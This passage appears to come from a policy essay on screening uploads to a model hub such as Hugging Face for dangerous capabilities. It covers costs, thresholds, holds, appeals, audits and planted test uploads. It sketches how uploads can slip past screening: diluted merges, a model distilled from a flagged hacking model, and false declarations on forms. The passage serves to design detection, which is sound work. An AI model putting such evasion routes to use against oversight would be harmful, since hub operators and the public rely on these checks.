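Suppose two of the 1,920 uploads are dangerous, one descended from a flagged model and the other unrelated to any. If the rule has a 90% chance of catching the descendant and a 50% chance of catching the other, it sends an average of 1.4 dangerous models to review. Recall is 70% and precision is 3.5%.

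The example hub has $10,000 a day to spend on review. Its reviewers give most of the queue a $50 automated test, but biological models go to an expert for half a day. An upload that fails the automated test gets eight more runs and half a day of an expert's time, which together cost $900. The hub also tests 24 randomly chosen uploads that the rule passed. The costs are based on the assumption that the test catches 90% of dangerous uploads and wrongly fails 5% of harmless ones.

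| Work | Uploads per day | Cost each | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and card reading | 1,920 | 3.5 cents | $67 |
| Automated test | 38 | $50 | $1,900 |
| Expert reading for biological models | 2 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Automated test of random passed uploads | 24 | $50 | $1,200 |
| Closer look after a bad result | 4 | $900 | $3,600 |
| Total | | | $7,767 |

The remaining $2,233 a day pays for one full $60,000 expert review about every 27 days. The hub should save these reviews for models that might join the flagged list, since the verdict on one such model can decide how to handle hundreds of later uploads. The two stages together catch fewer dangerous models than the triggers alone, because an upload has to trip a trigger and then fail the test to be caught. Recall falls to 70% × 90%, or 63%.

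### Which threshold to move

If uploads doubled to 4,800 a day and the rates stayed the same, the queue would grow to 80 and the cost to about $13,400. The hub would be $3,400 over budget before it paid for any full reviews.

The hub can decide which triggers to cut back by calculating how many uploads each one sends to review for every dangerous model it finds. If the figures are about 4 for fingerprints, 20 for biology, and 95 each for size and the card, cutting back the fingerprint trigger would save almost nothing and miss the largest number of dangerous models. The size and card triggers are the better ones to cut back. Each upload they send costs about $95 on average, because each gets a $50 test and 5% also get a $900 closer look. On the busier day, each of these two triggers sends 38 uploads, so halving both numbers would save about $3,600.

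Before moving the threshold, the hub should look at the uploads nearest to it, because a trigger's average can be misleading. If the models that failed all had more than 30 billion parameters, and several hundred with between 10 and 15 billion passed, then raising the threshold to 15 billion would miss few failing models. For the model card trigger, the hub could stop testing uploads that are built on very small base models and advertise only that refusals were removed. These changes would balance the day's budget but leave almost nothing for full reviews, so a hub that had permanently doubled in size would also need more money.

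A brief surge, such as the week after a popular release, doesn't justify a new threshold, because the hub can let the least suspicious uploads wait until their time limit runs out.

### Publish, watch or hold

Triage can end in three ways.

| Outcome | Which uploads | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | No trigger, or a good result on the test | Minutes without a test, one day with one |
| Publish and watch | Doubtful results, or a hold that ran out before anyone found a problem | Watched for eight weeks |
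| Hold | Waiting for a test, or failed one | One day for the automated test, five business days for a closer look, 20 for a full review |

Each hold needs a default outcome for when its time runs out, because otherwise a busy hub could block a model indefinitely without making a decision. If the model has not failed a test, the hub should publish it and monitor it. If it has failed one, publishing by default would be reckless, so a senior reviewer could extend the hold once, giving written reasons. After the extension, the hub would have to publish the model or formally restrict it.

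When the hub watches an upload, it reruns the rule whenever the weights change, checks new models built on the upload, and retests the upload if downloads rise quickly. Interest in a new model typically lasts about six weeks, so eight weeks of watching is enough. Watching won't retrieve copies people have downloaded, so it suits uploads that are probably harmless.

Hugging Face already uses something like a hold for content that breaks its rules. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told the owner of a flagged app that they could still open and edit it, and that the hub would reinstate it once they removed the offending material or added safeguards. A capability hold is harder to resolve because an uploader usually can't edit dangerous knowledge out of a finished model. The hub can still let qualified people use the model in the meantime. Özcan and colleagues point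 to dbGaP and UK Biobank, biomedical data collections open only to approved researchers, and to sandboxes where people can work with a model without getting its weights.

Uploaders also need a way to appeal. GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement* describes an internal process for requesting reinstatement or supplying more information. Hugging Face takes complaints by email, and according to ConductAtlas, users in the EU can then go to a certified outside body under the Digital Services Act. For a capability hold, the hub should tell the uploader which trigger fired and what the test measured, but not the exact threshold. Someone who had no part in the decision should answer the appeal within five business days. If the dispute is about the model's ancestry, that person can repeat the comparison with a different method.

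People who think the hub has wrongly published something should also be able to appeal. Mozilla accepts appeals both from users whose content it removed and from people whose reports led to no action. Reports about dangerous capabilities also need a private channel. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, which could direct people to the model who would misuse it.

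Finally, the hub should record the result of every step. In the letter that the Joint Economic Committee published, Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face how many tools capable of making nonconsensual intimate images it had identified and how many it had removed. These records would let the hub answer a similar question about capability review, and it needs the same numbers to set its thresholds.

### Three uploads

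The table below traces three uploads through the rule. The first is an accurately labelled fine-tune of a flagged model, made to answer questions about farm machinery. The second is an unlabelled merge of two fine-tunes of the same cleared base, with the flagged one weighted at one-quarter and the harmless one at three-quarters. The third is a small model that somebody trained from scratch on the outputs of a flagged hacking model and published with an empty model card.

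| Step | Honest fine-tune | Unlabelled merge | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | No match | No match | No match |
| Size | 8 billion, below threshold | 7 billion, below threshold | 3 billion, below threshold |
| Fingerprints | Caught | Caught only if the hub estimates the parents' shares | No match |
| Biology | Ordinary vocabulary | Ordinary vocabulary | Ordinary vocabulary |
| Card and form | Caught again, because it names the parent | Nothing declared | Nothing declared |

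The hub puts the honest uploader's fine-tune on hold for a day while it does the short review for descendants of flagged models. If the fine-tune still has its parent's hacking skills, the hub applies the same restrictions to it as to the parent. The hub should say that the uploader has done nothing wrong.

The merge is harder because a simple comparison shows only which family it belongs to. Casper and colleagues list mixed ancestry, and how to measure each parent's contribution, among the unsolved problems in tracing models. They also note that charting a whole platform would take millions of comparisons. A hub avoids most of that work by checking only for flagged models, which takes 19,200 comparisons a day in this example. If an upload's family includes a flagged model, the hub can then estimate each parent's share from the stored fingerprints. A share near 25% is far above the suggested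 5% threshold, so the merge gets a capability test.

No step catches the distilled model, and the compulsory form doesn't help if the uploader lies on it. Under the rule, the hub publishes the model within minutes and will discover the mistake only by luck, through an outside report, or by checking uploads that passed.

### Finding what the rule misses

If a hub reviews only the uploads that trip a trigger, it can't tell how many dangerous models it lets through. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same problem in screening programmes where only people with a positive result get the definitive test. Researchers then can't directly estimate how many people with negative results are ill.

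Random audits supply the missing information, though slowly. Auditing 24 passed uploads a day comes to 8,760 a year. Suppose the auditors find nothing dangerous. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain how to interpret such a result for surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from finding the rate p at which a run of n clean cases would have only a 5% chance:

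(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For the hub, 3/8,760 is 0.034%. The hub passes about 2,360 uploads a day, or 861,000 a year, so even if a year of audits found no dangerous models, it could still have missed up to about 300. That limit assumes the auditors' test catches every dangerous model. If it caught only 60% of them, the limit would be about 500.

In the worked example, the triggers miss 0.6 dangerous uploads a day, or about 220 a year. On average, the audits would find about two of these, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of finding none. A hub should therefore never take a year without such finds as proof that the rule works.

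The hub can learn more from the same 24 audits by choosing which uploads to audit. Copies of cleared models and simple speech recognisers are unlikely to be dangerous. If 1,000 of the passed uploads each day are general language models with between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and the hub draws all its audits from them, a year without finding a missed model would limit the number missed in that group to about 125. The hub would learn nothing about the other passed uploads, so a few audits should still cover those.

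Planted test uploads give faster answers. Staff choose a harmless model, so nobody has to create anything dangerous, secretly add it to the flagged list, and publish fine-tunes, merges and converted copies of it from ordinary-looking accounts. If the rule catches 90 out of 100, its recall for those kinds of derivative is probably between about 82% and 95%, and the hub learns which step failed for the other ten. These tests don't measure how often real uploaders use each kind of change. They also cover only the changes the staff thought of, so the hub could ask outside researchers to prepare some of the uploads.

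The hub can also retest uploads that become popular. Retesting the most downloaded 1.5% of passed uploads, excluding copies, would mean about 28 tests a day at $95 each. That would cost nearly $2,700 a day, more than is left in the example budget. Retesting the top 0.5% would mean about nine tests a day, for roughly $900. The hub should choose uploads by their downloads in the first few days rather than wait for a large total.

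When any of these checks finds a dangerous model, the hub should add it to the flagged list and search the stored fingerprints for its relatives. It should also rerun the rule on the model to see how close each trigger came to firing. If the model had 9 billion parameters, lowering the size threshold might catch the next dangerous model of that size. If no trigger came close, as with the distilled model, a different threshold won't help, and the hub should put more of its budget into testing randomly chosen small models.
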